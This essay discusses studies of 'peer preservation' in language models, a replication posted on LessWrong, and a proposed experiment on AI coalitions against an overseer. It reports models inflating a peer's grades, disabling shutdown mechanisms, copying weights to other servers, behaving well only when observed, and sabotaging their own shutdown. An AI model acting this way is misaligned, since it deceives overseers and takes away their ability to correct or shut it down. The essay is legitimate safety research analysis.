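In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models protect one another from humans. They asked one model to grade another's work, or to manage a server that held the other's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the first model did its job properly, humans would shut down or delete the second. Some models inflated the grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. Fortune (2026) quotes Dawn Song, one of the researchers, as saying the prompt did not mention peer preservation. So the models were not obeying an instruction to protect each other, although the scenarios described how well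 they had worked together before.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, repeated the test with five of the original eight models. It gave the other model a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, based on its past cooperation. As in the original study, models generally did more to protect a trusted partner. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran their own test on Gemini with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed something.

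The effect of trust is some evidence against balancing. States that face a common danger often ally with partners they distrust, as Britain did with the Soviet Union in 1941. If models were protecting each other out of a common fear of humans, a poor record of cooperation should matter less.

The replication also compared AI partners with human ones. In some runs, the model graded a human employee whose employer would fire them for a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of humans did not differ significantly from protection of AI systems. In a second article, Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers' suggestion that they may have found "something resembling AI solidarity". The human comparison is good evidence against that, and it better fits their other suggestions that models have a general aversion to harming others or have learned from human writing to protect them.

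Some outside observers are more sceptical. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that the apparent loyalty is "statistical mimicry of human social behavior", and quotes Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who thinks "models are just doing weird things". The sceptics may be right about the cause, but the behaviour is still a problem for people who use one model to supervise another.

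If models protected one another as a strategy for gaining allies, we might expect more capable models to do it more. In the replication, the larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally did it less, although the decline was uneven. This is weak evidence against the strategic explanation, because larger models may be better at noticing they are being tested.

The researchers also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. Its total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. But it copied weights to another server less often, with the rate falling from 9.1% to 2.8%, and it more often behaved well only under observation, with the rate rising from 0.7% to 5.0%. A coder who recorded only copied weights would conclude that training had removed more than two-thirds of the misbehaviour.

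Press reports of a newer study by Thilo Hagendorff's team in Stuttgart show how easily such a figure can change meaning. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), 38% of AI agents sabotaged their own shutdown. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. An agent's resistance to its own shutdown is self-protection, which is little evidence about alliances. And 38% of cases need not mean 38% of agents, since a few agents could account for most of the cases.

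### An experiment that could count balancing

None of these experiments let AI systems with different goals choose between allying against humans and siding with them. To test that choice, researchers could give four different models conflicting goals and place them under an overseer able to shut them down. Each model could ally with others against the overseer, side with the overseer, act alone or do nothing.

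The researchers would need to vary the overseer's strength separately from its stated intentions. If alliances became more common as the overseer grew stronger, even when it credibly promised to leave the models running, the models would be balancing against power. If alliances became more common only when the overseer planned to erase the models' goals, the models would be balancing against threat. Some runs should replace the human overseer with an AI system to test whether the overseer being human matters. Others should describe the same choices without international relations terms, to reduce the chance that the models are repeating a textbook.

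The researchers should report both how often each model joined an alliance and how often a coalition formed, because we can't work out either figure from the other without knowing how closely the models' choices are linked.
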